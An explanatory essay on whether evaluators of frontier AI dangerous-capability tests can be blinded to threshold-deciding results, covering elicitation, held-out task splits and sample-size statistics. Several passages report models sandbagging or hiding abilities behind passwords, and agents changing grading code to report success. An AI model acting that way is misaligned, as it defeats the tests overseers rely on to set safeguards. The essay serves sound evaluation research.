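# Can evaluators of frontier AI be kept blind to the results that decide whether a capability threshold is crossed?

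## What would be hidden, from whom, and why?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. The companies that build them, and some government institutes, test them for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. The results help decide which safeguards a model needs and whether the company releases it. The people who run these tests make many choices, often while they can see the scores, and knowing which way a result is leaning may affect what they choose. Other sciences address this problem with blinding, which means withholding a specific piece of information from a specific person until that person has fixed their choices.

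The results matter because they decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that itself evaluates models, lists such thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies published at the time. OpenAI, for instance, commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

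### From a score to a safeguard

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a threshold called CB-1 for chemical and biological weapons of known types. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with the potential for catastrophic damage. A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons and the scarce experts needed to develop them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) matches CB-1 with classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, access controls for trusted users exempt from the classifiers, bounties for people who find ways round the safeguards, and security against theft of the model itself. Customers can see the effect in two products that share one underlying model, as described in Anthropic's *Introducing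 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields must apply for access to Mythos.

The clearest example of how a test score informs such a decision is the previous version, Mythos 5.1. Developers publish a system card, an account of their testing, with each major model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that version gives the scores and the marks above which the company considers a score notable. On two long virology tasks, which involve designing the whole process of acquiring a pathogen, the mark was 0.80 and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions that include images, the mark was the human expert average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. Another test asked for DNA fragments that would evade gene-synthesis companies' screening.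 The lower of its two levels of concern required success on all ten target pathogens, and the model succeeded on one. The human experts who worked with the model also disagreed. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero out of four.

Anthropic concluded from these mixed results that the model's capabilities may cross CB-1. It wrote that full confidence was difficult, treated the model conservatively as having CB-1 capabilities, and applied the corresponding safeguards. No single score above decided the outcome, but each was a threshold-relevant result, meaning a score or judgement that bears directly on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

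The 0.81 cleared its mark by one hundredth. Any such score depends on the configuration, meaning the full setup under test (the model version, prompts, tools, settings and budget). Anthropic took several of its CB-1 scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals were lowering performance. That choice was sensible, since a refusal can mask an ability, but choices of this sort can plausibly move a score by more than a hundredth. It mattered little here because Anthropic was already treating earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities. It would matter much more for the first model to approach a threshold.

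There is also room for judgement after the scores are in. Anthropic admits in its policy that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. When the company decided that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but asked in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter review of the system card, what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Developers can also act before a threshold is met. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, points out that Anthropic added protections against both known and novel weapons for Mythos 5, although it had found that the model met only the lower threshold.

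### Four roles, and what each could do without

A decision about a model involves four roles. An elicitor adjusts prompts, tools, settings or fine-tuning to draw out the best performance the model can give. A scorer marks the model's output. An interpreter turns the marks into a finding about the threshold, and a decision-maker chooses the safeguards and approves or delays the release.

One team often does several of these jobs. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house. Under its policy, internal experts assess the risks and draft the periodic report on them, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final determination. This separates the decision from the assessment, but the same group of experts still handles elicitation, scoring and interpretation. Outsiders do some of the scoring. For example, Dyno Therapeutics,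 a biotechnology company, graded the model's work on a test of RNA design. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, most companies keep their assessment teams apart from the teams that build the models. Some also separate assessors from decision-makers, so that technical staff can work without direct pressure from the project.

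Blinding limits what people know about the result, whereas separating duties only changes who has a stake in it. An independent tester who can see the score approaching a threshold is as unblinded as an employee. Blinding usually starts by dividing the tasks into two sets. Elicitors may see every output and score on a development set while they tune, and a held-out set is kept apart for the final measurement. Five pieces of information could then stay hidden from at least some of the people involved, for at least part of the time.

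| Could it stay hidden? | Elicitor | Scorer | Interpreter | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task content | Yes, for held-out tasks | No | In part | Yes |
| Model identity | Hardly | Yes | Until the finding is written | No |
| Individual outcomes | Yes, for held-out tasks | Only other scorers' marks | Until the analysis is fixed | Yes |
| Total score | Yes, for held-out tasks | Yes | Until the decision rule is fixed | Until the decision rule is fixed |
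| The threshold itself | Only if unpublished | Yes | Briefly | No |

Scorers are the easiest to blind. Someone marking a written laboratory plan needs only the plan and a marking scheme. Knowing the model's name, the running total or the threshold score could lead them to read a doubtful answer generously or harshly. Software now does much of the marking, which shifts the discretion to whoever writes the grading rules. Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic grader on its DNA test may exclude some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not yield a working virus. Anyone who fixes such a grader after seeing the total is making a choice that could affect whether the model crosses the threshold.

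Elicitors are harder to blind. They spend days adjusting prompts and tools to suit the model, so hiding its identity from them is close to impossible. The threshold is almost as hard to hide if the developer has published the mark, as Anthropic has with its 0.80, and where no numerical mark exists there is nothing definite to hide. The held-out tasks and the scores on them can still be hidden. A sealed score is a held-out score that someone has computed but not shown to the elicitors. The custodian is the person or body that keeps it, and unblinding is when the custodian reveals it under an agreed rule.

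Interpreters and decision-makers have to see the results eventually, so the useful safeguard for them is preregistration, which means recording the tests, the analysis and the decision rule before results exist. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may sometimes do this to prevent confirmation bias and "fishing" for particular results. It also cautions that evaluators often discover a test's flaws only while running it, so a plan fixed in advance may measure the wrong thing.

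### Hidden data and hidden scores

"Blind" testing of AI can also mean keeping the test data hidden, which is easy to confuse with blinding evaluators to results. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a testing programme of this kind for AI models in general, with no capability thresholds attached. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs and scores them in a closed environment. The first subjects are quantum dots, genomics data and video events, according to the programme's web page, NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

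Hiding the test data from developers is meant to prevent contamination, which occurs when test material gets into a model's training data and the model can reproduce answers it should have had to work out. NIST calls this testing on "blind data", but the scores are not hidden. Developers learn how their models performed, and a public leaderboard lists each model with its task, score and measure of uncertainty. That suits a programme meant to help developers understand their models, but hiding only the data would not prevent an evaluator from reacting to a score by tuning further or stopping.

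In the reverse arrangement, a team could tune a model on a public test while a custodian sealed the results. The team could not steer towards a score it never saw, but the score would still be too high if the model had seen the answers in training. A test that decides a threshold therefore needs protection both from contamination, which distorts scores regardless of what anyone wants, and from motivated choices, which push scores in the direction somebody prefers. Anthropic's work with Dyno partly protects against contamination. The sequences in its tests are unpublished, and in one test the model submits its predictions only once, so it cannot adapt to its score. These measures do not determine what the evaluators may see, or when.

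### Two opposite pulls

An evaluator at a company with a launch date has a reason to stop tuning while the score is safely low, because more work can only bring the score closer to the threshold, and crossing it would mean new safeguards and perhaps a delay. The evaluator can always cite a lack of time, since this kind of testing typically takes between a few days and a couple of weeks. In contrast, a researcher who suspects that a model is dangerous, or whose institute exists to find danger, has a reason to keep trying configurations until one gives an alarming result. There is a principled case for leaning that way because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running an additional test.

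Neither pull requires dishonesty, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a threshold of 80, and the model passes 74. Of the 26 failures, 8 are spurious failures, meaning that they were caused by a bug, a refusal or another easily fixed fault rather than a lack of ability. An evaluator who goes through the failures fixes these 8, sees the model pass them, and reports 82, while one who is content with 74 reports that score without checking. Every fix is correct, but whether the model crosses the threshold depends on whether the evaluator wanted to check the failures.

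The upward pull can produce an error from chance alone. Suppose the model's true pass rate is 75% and an elicitor tries 20 equally good configurations. On 100 tasks, each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or about 4.3 percentage points. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 rates will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, at roughly 83%. If the elicitor reports that best run, the model will appear to have crossed the 80% mark even though its true rate is below it.

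How often either happens is hard to establish, because published records show weak elicitation more readily than the reason for it. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best, or prompting the model to reason step by step. It judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models to be low. It also reported that one round of testing had finished three days late because the teams were improving their elicitation. An outsider cannot tell from this whether a gap came from haste, inexperience or satisfaction with a low score. Blinding is appealing partly because it doesn't require anyone to determine the cause.

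Medicine and physics adopted blinding for similar reasons. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who received the drug, because hope can affect what patients report and what doctors record. Particle physicists often hide the part of their data where a new signal would appear, or add a secret constant to the quantity they are measuring, until they have decided which events to keep and how to correct for the instrument's errors. Otherwise they might stop looking for mistakes once the answer looks right.

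A physicist can settle many of those choices on simulated data. An elicitor can do less this way, because finding out what a particular model can do requires watching it try. Failed attempts show where a prompt is unclear or a tool is broken, and they may also give signs of sandbagging, which is a model performing below its real ability on a test. But the same attempts show roughly where the score stands, so blinding the elicitor to the score means withholding data that elicitation needs. An evaluator who sees everything is open to both pressures, while one who sees nothing is likely to underestimate the model, which can lead to a dangerous model being released without the safeguards it needs.

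## Why does capability elicitation need to see how the model performs?

Capability elicitation works by repeated correction. A score shows how often a model failed, but to improve the configuration, an elicitor needs to know why. Many dangerous-capability tests use agents, models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. A program called a scaffold connects the model to the tools and returns their output to it. Each attempt leaves a transcript of the instructions, the model's reasoning and actions, the tools' output and the final answer.

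The elicitor runs the model on a set of tasks, reads the transcripts of the failed attempts, and sorts the failures by cause. The elicitor then changes the configuration to remove one cause and runs the tasks again. If the change helps, the elicitor keeps it and starts on the remaining failures.

In an invented example, a model attempts 50 tasks that each ask it to analyse a program and save its findings in a named file. A bug in the scaffold cuts off long instructions, and on 30 of the tasks the missing part includes the file name. The model passes 11 of the 20 unaffected tasks and none of the other 30. The transcripts show that on the affected tasks it usually completes a competent analysis, prints it on the screen and stops, so the grader finds no file. An elicitor who saw only the score of 11 out of 50 could reasonably conclude that the model was weak, and might add more advice to the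 prompt, which would push even more of the instructions past the cut-off. An elicitor who has read the transcripts repairs the scaffold and runs the 30 tasks again, and the model passes 18 of them, for a total of 29.

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a similar fault that METR found in real tests. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in their developers' own coding scaffolds, then looked for tasks on which these did much worse than METR's general-purpose scaffolds. Some transcripts showed that the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR rescored those attempts.

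### Which failures count against the model

An elicitor should not repair every failure, because some of them reflect what the model cannot do. In guidelines from 2024, METR divided failures into three kinds:

- **Spurious failures** have a single fix that works on almost any task. METR's examples include a truncated prompt and a refusal on ethical grounds.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept.
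- **Tradeoffs** have a fix that helps on one task but may do harm on others. A model that checks every step may run out of budget before it finishes, for instance, but telling it to hurry could make it careless elsewhere.

METR asks elicitors to remove all spurious failures during tuning and to make a good-faith effort to fix real ones. They may treat a tradeoff as spurious, or try to fix it during tuning and count whatever remains as real. The guidelines also call for fixing spurious failures that appear in the final run, which is awkward if the score is sealed.

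The boundaries between the three kinds of failure depend on judgement. METR lists giving up on a task with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure, but giving up too easily on a particular approach as a tradeoff. The same transcript could fit either description. METR accepts in its overview of the guidelines that misclassified failures can make the final estimate too low or too high. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not confirmed by experiment that the three kinds are distinct in practice.

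Researchers have since collected much more evidence on why agents fail, although it does not directly test METR's division. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of transcripts and checked the patterns they found against reports from several testing organisations. Tool errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks in some evaluations. A scoring bug in one set of tasks led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and overly strict grading in another to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Evaluators who see only pass/fail totals cannot tell such faults from a lack of ability.

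Refusals can be equally hard to spot. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an audit of 6,390 transcripts by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. One model had refused roughly 30% of its tasks through the tool for submitting answers, so the refusals looked like attempts. Conflicting instructions can also lower scores. In one test covered by *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that compares agents across many tests, the task instructions required a blank answer if the model could not find the information, while the scaffold's instructions required the model to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Models sometimes submitted their explanation for not answering and lost marks for it.

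Faults can also raise a score. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that found the answers on the web or changed the grading code to report success. Elicitors therefore need to read the transcripts of successful attempts as well as failed ones, or they will correct only the errors that lower the score.

### How much elicitation can change a score

AISI writes in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, the computation used to train a model. The figure comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023). They reviewed published techniques, such as fine-tuning a model to use a web browser, and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques were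 equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, so the estimates did not all fall between five and twenty. The review included no new experiments and covers only techniques from 2023 or earlier. It is good evidence that elicitation can improve performance a great deal, but a poor guide to how much it will improve a particular model today.

Direct measurements of how much elicitation helps vary widely. In 2024 METR ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks that METR had not used for tuning. The raw model passed about 5%, and OpenAI's later training for following instructions and using tools raised this to about 30%. METR's own work on prompts, tools and the selection of actions raised it to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant. The 2026 comparison described above also found no significant advantage for the developers' scaffolds over METR's.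 Once a model has competent basic elicitation, a more elaborate scaffold may add little.

In other results, the scaffold had large effects that depended on the model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In the most extreme cases, switching to a scaffold built for the test gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. But on one test of general assistant skills, the same switch helped some models and hurt others, so an elicitor could not have picked the best scaffold for each model without trying the scaffolds on it.

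The largest recent gains come from letting models work longer. Evaluators usually limit an attempt by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model reads and writes. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular raised those limits in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. For about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average attempt at the higher limit cost only about $10, though a full evaluation needs many tasks and repeated attempts.

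In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the work to other fields. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with limits at least ten times the usual ones. The models could summarise earlier work when they filled their context windows, and could submit an answer repeatedly. In one version, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. In the other, it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. Repeated submissions helped on every test, but the value of feedback varied. Evaluators who include such feedback should ask whether an attacker would have it too, since a hacker can usually see whether a break-in worked, but someone following a laboratory procedure may not find out for weeks.

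In *More compute, more capability*, AISI measures the effect by the length of hacking task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, increasing the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. But on a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, and METR found that quadrupling the budget of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed its result. Evaluators therefore have to see how performance changes with budget for the model and field they are testing. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration.

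### Models trained to hide an ability

The work described so far mostly assumes that the model is trying to succeed. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues instead trained models to reveal an ability only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Because they had the password, they knew how well each model could really perform. They hid the ability in some models by ordinary training and in others by circuit-breaking, a method that disrupts the model's internal processing and makes the ability harder to recover. They tested the models on programming problems and on multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction.

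On the multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability in both groups of models. The researchers put worked examples in the prompt or supplied the opening words of an answer, and combining techniques helped. On the programming problems, prompting failed for the circuit-broken models. They recovered the ability only through fine-tuning, either on good demonstrations or on examples that taught the model not to refuse. Activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals while it runs, did not work. The researchers recommended fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it.

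*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) has since revised the finding on activation steering. A different form of steering matched fine-tuning on password-locked models without changing their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. However, a correction fitted to abilities hidden through training did not transfer to abilities hidden through a prompt, or the reverse. An elicitor who does not know how a model is hiding an ability may have to try several methods and watch the results.

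These experiments offer some support for blind elicitation. A fixed instruction to fine-tune every model would have worked well in the Elicitation Game, and evaluators could have followed it without seeing any scores. But in practice, evaluators often lack good demonstrations or the access that fine-tuning requires. They also have no password, so they can only infer from the model's behaviour whether it has an ability they have not yet elicited.

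Password-locked models may also be too easy a test. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) cautions that naturally hidden abilities may involve different internal processes. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds that models which sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning may be harder to elicit. In that study, a team looked for sandbagging while blinded, and the researchers explored several promising techniques only after the game ended. They did not treat success at that stage as strong evidence that the team could have won while blinded.

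### METR's attempt to bound o1

METR's tests of OpenAI's o1 models in 2024 show how a short evaluation can end before the elicitor has learned enough. METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and tested them until 9 September, according to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* of that month. In a basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than public models and struggled to use its tools. METR adapted the scaffold, partly by having the agent choose among several options at each step, and o1-preview then performed about as well as the best public model did in the basic scaffold. Only a small proportion of the remaining failures seemed to reflect fundamental limits, and METR could not confidently say how capable the model might be with more work.

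OpenAI's second *o1 System Card* (2024) reports the same thing for an early version of the full o1. With a tailored scaffold, the model performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task. METR still judged about 70% of the model's failures likely to be spurious, and it did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. The measured score was therefore a poor upper limit on what the model could do, though quick repairs might not have turned most failures into successes, because METR's definition of spurious failures includes faults that need some fine-tuning to correct.

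When METR later assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used more information from OpenAI, including the model's reasoning traces and OpenAI's statements about how the model was trained and elicited. Blinded evaluators would still need this kind of information to avoid the problem that arose with o1.

### Do elicitors need the total score?

The evidence above shows that elicitors need to see why tasks fail and which changes help, but it doesn't show that they need to see the total score or how far it is from the threshold.

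Suppose an elicitor runs configurations A and B on the same *n* tasks. Let *a* be the number that only A passes, *b* the number that only B passes, and *c* the number that both pass. B's advantage is

(*b* + *c*)/*n* − (*a* + *c*)/*n* = (*b* − *a*)/*n*

The tasks that both configurations pass cancel out when their scores are compared. If B gains 12 tasks out of 100 and loses 4, it leads by 8 percentage points, with a standard error of √(*b* + *a* − (*b* − *a*)²/*n*)/*n*, or about 3.9 points. Neither figure depends on *c* or on the threshold, so the elicitor has the same reason to prefer B, and the same uncertainty, whether both configurations pass 20 of the tasks or 60.

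Some useful checks do depend on the model's level of performance. METR's guidelines treat a low success rate on easy tasks as a sign of poor elicitation, and a new model should not be noticeably worse than its predecessors at basic skills such as following instructions. METR also recommends running the whole procedure on a familiar model to see whether the score is reasonable. Elicitors also need tasks of suitable difficulty, because they cannot compare two configurations that both fail every task. But these checks compare the model with other models or with the difficulty of the tasks, and elicitors can carry them out without knowing the score that decides whether the threshold is crossed.

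Elicitors therefore don't need to see the total score. But anyone who reads all the transcripts can count the passes, so the score that decides whether the threshold is crossed would have to come from held-out tasks.

### Deciding when to stop

The best argument for showing elicitors the model's level of performance is that they need it to decide when to stop. A failed search cannot prove that no better configuration exists, so how much more work is worthwhile depends on whether it could change the decision. Suppose the threshold is 80 tasks out of 100. If the model passes 10, another week of tuning is very unlikely to matter. If it passes 74, another week could matter a great deal. If it passes 85 and none of those passes are false, it has already crossed the threshold, and further tuning cannot change that.

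Token budgets present the same problem. AISI found that each doubling of the budget on its hacking tasks raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Its illustrative example is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If that trend continued, one more doubling would take the model past a threshold of 35%, while reaching 60% would take between five and six doublings, or about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt. Evaluators who know the model's current success rate can see that the next doubling is well worth running if the threshold is 35%, but probably not if it is 60%.

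An elicitor can still follow a stopping rule that does not use the model's performance level. Under METR's guidelines, tuning ends when the elicitor has dealt with all the spurious failures and has either addressed every major type of failure or addressed the five most important causes and found new types emerging. AISI is working on a rule that would set a minimum budget by checking whether a model has stopped achieving more as compute increases. Developers could also base the amount of effort on what a plausible attacker could put in, since AISI already uses elicitation experiments to compare what attackers with different skills and resources could achieve.

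Each rule has weaknesses. Elicitors can delay reaching the fifth cause by lumping failures together, or reach it early by splitting them up. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a curve may flatten because of a time limit rather than a lack of ability. On hacking tasks, it may keep rising beyond what the evaluators can afford to spend. Estimates of what attackers could spend are uncertain, and the same money buys more computation as prices fall. Still, a developer can choose any of these rules before testing starts, and an outsider can check afterwards whether the elicitors followed it.

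A fixed rule also wastes effort on models far from the threshold. METR thought a small, experienced team could complete its full procedure within a month, which is a long time to spend on a model plainly too weak to be dangerous. Evaluators currently adjust their effort. In 2025, METR spent about one workday on elicitation for each of several DeepSeek and Qwen models, less than it had spent on some earlier models, and warned that other scaffolds might work much better.

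A manager who knew the score could make that adjustment instead, assigning more time when the result was close, while the elicitors continued to choose prompts and tools by reading the model's failures. The elicitors could infer from the extra time that the model was near the threshold, although they might not know on which side. Elicitors who can see the score face a worse problem, because when the result is close, the score is most useful for deciding how long to continue, but a preference for one outcome can also most easily affect that decision.

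## Can elicitors tune on some tasks while scores on others stay hidden?

Elicitors can do this with a method that machine-learning researchers have long used for a different purpose. A system tuned on a set of examples usually does better on those examples than on new ones, so researchers tune on one part of their data and measure on another. A blinded evaluation keeps that division and adds rules about who sees the final measurement. It has six steps:

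1. Allocate the tasks. The custodian divides them at random into a development set and a held-out set, with a similar mix of subjects and difficulty in each, and records the rule that will decide whether the held-out score crosses the threshold.
2. Tune on the development set. Elicitors work with full access to its transcripts and scores until they meet a stopping rule chosen beforehand.
3. Freeze and record the configuration. The elicitors hand over the full configuration, including its code, and change nothing afterwards.
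4. Run the held-out set once. Someone other than the elicitors runs the frozen configuration. "Once" refers to the configuration, which may attempt each task several times.
5. Seal the scores. The custodian stores the scores and transcripts where the elicitors cannot open them.
6. Unblind. When the agreed conditions hold, the custodian reveals the scores, and the interpreters apply the rule recorded in step 1.

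The first four steps are ordinary machine-learning practice, although many projects skip the written decision rule or run the final test more than once. Blinding adds the last two steps and has someone other than the elicitors do step 4. In an ordinary project, the engineer who tuned the system also runs the final test and sees the score immediately, so only self-discipline stops the engineer from tuning again if the score is disappointing.

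Good records make a broken promise easier to detect. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, published *Best Practice*. It advises evaluators to save full logs with the model version, the exact version of the code and all settings, and to tag each run as debugging, development or final test. An outsider can then check whether the "final" run was the only one. It also describes preregistration as best practice, including approval of a draft results report before the evaluators start setting up the model.

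### How to divide the tasks

The International Network recommends three separate sets of test items. Evaluators first use an exploratory set of two to five items to see how the model behaves. They then compare prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items. They use the evaluation set, typically 20–30%, only for the final result, and should not look at it while tuning. The Network calls tuning on the data used for the reported result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

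These percentages are a rule of thumb, according to a footnote. The absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is what typically matters, so an evaluator with a very large pool of items would not need to use 70–80% of it for tuning. The same applies to the evaluation set. Holding out a quarter of the pool gives 500 items if there are 2,000 questions, which is plenty for most purposes, but only 15 if there are 60 tasks.

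According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR elicits on a small development set, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures, and then moves to a separate, larger test set. In its 2024 protocol, METR suggested using the public part of its task suite for development and the private part for testing. It expected elicitors to write extra tasks for a "train" set, so that they could improve performance on the development tasks without fitting the configuration to them.

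The two approaches suit different tests. The International Network's document covers automatically graded questions, which are usually easy to run in large numbers. It excludes tests of agents, although the Network considers many of the document's practices relevant to them. METR's tasks can take a skilled person hours, and an elicitor can find several things to fix in one transcript.

Using more tasks for development makes it easier to identify the better configuration, but it makes the held-out score less precise. Suppose an evaluator has 100 tasks to split between the two uses. Suppose also that 20% of tasks are passed only by configuration B and 10% only by configuration A, so B's true pass rate is 10 percentage points higher. With 75 development tasks, the measured difference has a standard error of √((0.20 + 0.10 − 0.10²)/75), or 6.2 points, and B comes out ahead about 95% of the time.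 With 25 development tasks, the standard error is 10.8 points, and B comes out ahead about 82% of the time. If the model's true pass rate is 60%, the held-out score has a standard error of 9.8 points with 25 held-out tasks and 5.7 points with 75.

METR's proportions of development to held-out tasks look better for a threshold decision, because elicitors with few development tasks can still learn a good deal by reading the transcripts closely, but this cannot make up for a held-out set that is too small.

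### Why the winning configuration looks too good

The best of several development scores tends to be too high by chance alone, as in the earlier example with 20 configurations. If elicitors try *k* equally good configurations on *n* tasks, each with a true pass rate of *p*, the best score will on average be about

*p* + *c* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *c* is the expected value of the largest of *k* random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten configurations, *c* is 1.54. On 50 tasks with a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 7.1 points, and 1.54 × 7.1 gives about 11. The best configuration would therefore score about 61% on average.

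The 11-point figure assumes that the chance errors are independent, but configurations of the same model tend to fail on the same hard tasks, so their scores rise and fall together. If the correlation between any two errors is *r*, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to 7.7 points.

The held-out set removes this inflation because luck on those tasks didn't affect the choice. If the elicitors' winner runs on 50 new tasks, its expected score is 50% again. An elicitor who picked the lowest of the ten scores in the hope of staying below a threshold would gain nothing.

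Splitting the tasks corrects for luck but not for poor elicitation, because configurations that really differ will still differ on the held-out set. If an elicitor stops early or chooses a scaffold that does not suit the model, the held-out score will accurately measure a badly elicited model.

In its 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR treats a development score significantly above the test score as a possible sign of overfitting, where elicitors have fitted the configuration to particular tasks. The sign is stronger if the model also fails in different ways on the two sets. Ideally, evaluators would then test a less closely fitted agent to see whether the tuning had lowered the test score. In a blinded evaluation, only the custodian could make this comparison before unblinding. The custodian should expect some gap, because choosing among ten configurations can produce an 11-point gap even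 if the tuning has not lowered the test score.

### How many held-out tasks a threshold needs

Suppose the threshold is a pass rate of 70%, and the developer has to show that its model is below it. The evaluators accept a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model that is exactly at 70%. They also want an 80% chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 60%. The number of held-out tasks they need is approximately

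*n* = [(*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

Here *p*₀ is the threshold, *p*₁ is the model's true rate, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the normal-distribution values for the two error rates, 1.645 and 0.842. This gives

*n* = [(1.645 × 0.458 + 0.842 × 0.490) / 0.10]² ≈ 136

A standard correction for the fact that a model passes a whole number of tasks raises the answer to about 146. The number needed depends heavily on how close the model is to the threshold:

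| Model's true pass rate | Held-out tasks needed for a 70% threshold | Total tasks if a quarter are held out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 140 |
| 55% | 62 | 248 |
| 60% | 136 | 544 |
| 65% | 534 | 2,136 |

Few tests of agents have enough tasks to distinguish close scores. METR runs each model about 1,000 times, six times per task, which implies roughly 170 tasks. That would be enough to tell a score of 60% from one of 70% if all the tasks were equally relevant to the threshold. But METR's tasks vary greatly in length, and a threshold for day-long work would depend mainly on the longest ones.

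Running each task more often helps less than adding tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed the mixed tasks half the time, differences between tasks would account for two-thirds of the variance in its results, and luck on each attempt for one-third. Six runs per task would then reduce the variance by 28%. With the same proportions, the evaluators in the example would need about 98 tasks instead of 136, but 588 runs instead of 136. Even with unlimited runs, they would need about 91 tasks.

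Whether differences between tasks count as error depends on what the threshold refers to. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, which introduces a publication on statistical models for AI testing, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated runs are enough to estimate accuracy on the fixed set, but estimates for the wider population also depend on which questions were in the test. NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. A capability threshold is about what people could do with a model in the world, so accuracy on the wider population, with its larger margin of error, is usually the relevant measure.

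The decision rule determines whom a small test disadvantages. The 2024 METR protocol considers a developer whose safety argument requires 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold. If the confidence interval includes the threshold, the developer must either keep rerunning all the tasks until the interval falls below it, correcting for early stopping, or treat the model as above the threshold. With only 30 held-out tasks, a model with a true success rate of 60% would be shown to be below a 70% threshold about three times in ten. The other seven times, the developer would add safeguards that the model may not need.

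If the rule instead treated a model as below the threshold until the test showed otherwise, a model with a true rate of 80% would go undetected on those 30 tasks about three times in four. That rule would give developers a reason to keep the test small.

A custodian can apply METR's rule while telling the elicitors only that the evaluation is still running. If the custodian plans at most two looks at the interval and allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly clearing the model at each, the total chance of wrongly clearing it is at most 5%.

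### Looking at the held-out set more than once

Elicitors will sometimes want a second try at the held-out set, for example because they have found a better scaffold or the first result looks implausible. If they have seen the first score, it can influence what they try next, and after several rounds they are tuning on the held-out set.

The damage can be large because each choice depends on earlier answers. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions an analyst can safely ask of *n* data points may grow roughly exponentially with *n* if no question depends on earlier answers. If questions do depend on earlier answers and the analyst takes no precautions, the number grows only roughly in proportion to *n*.

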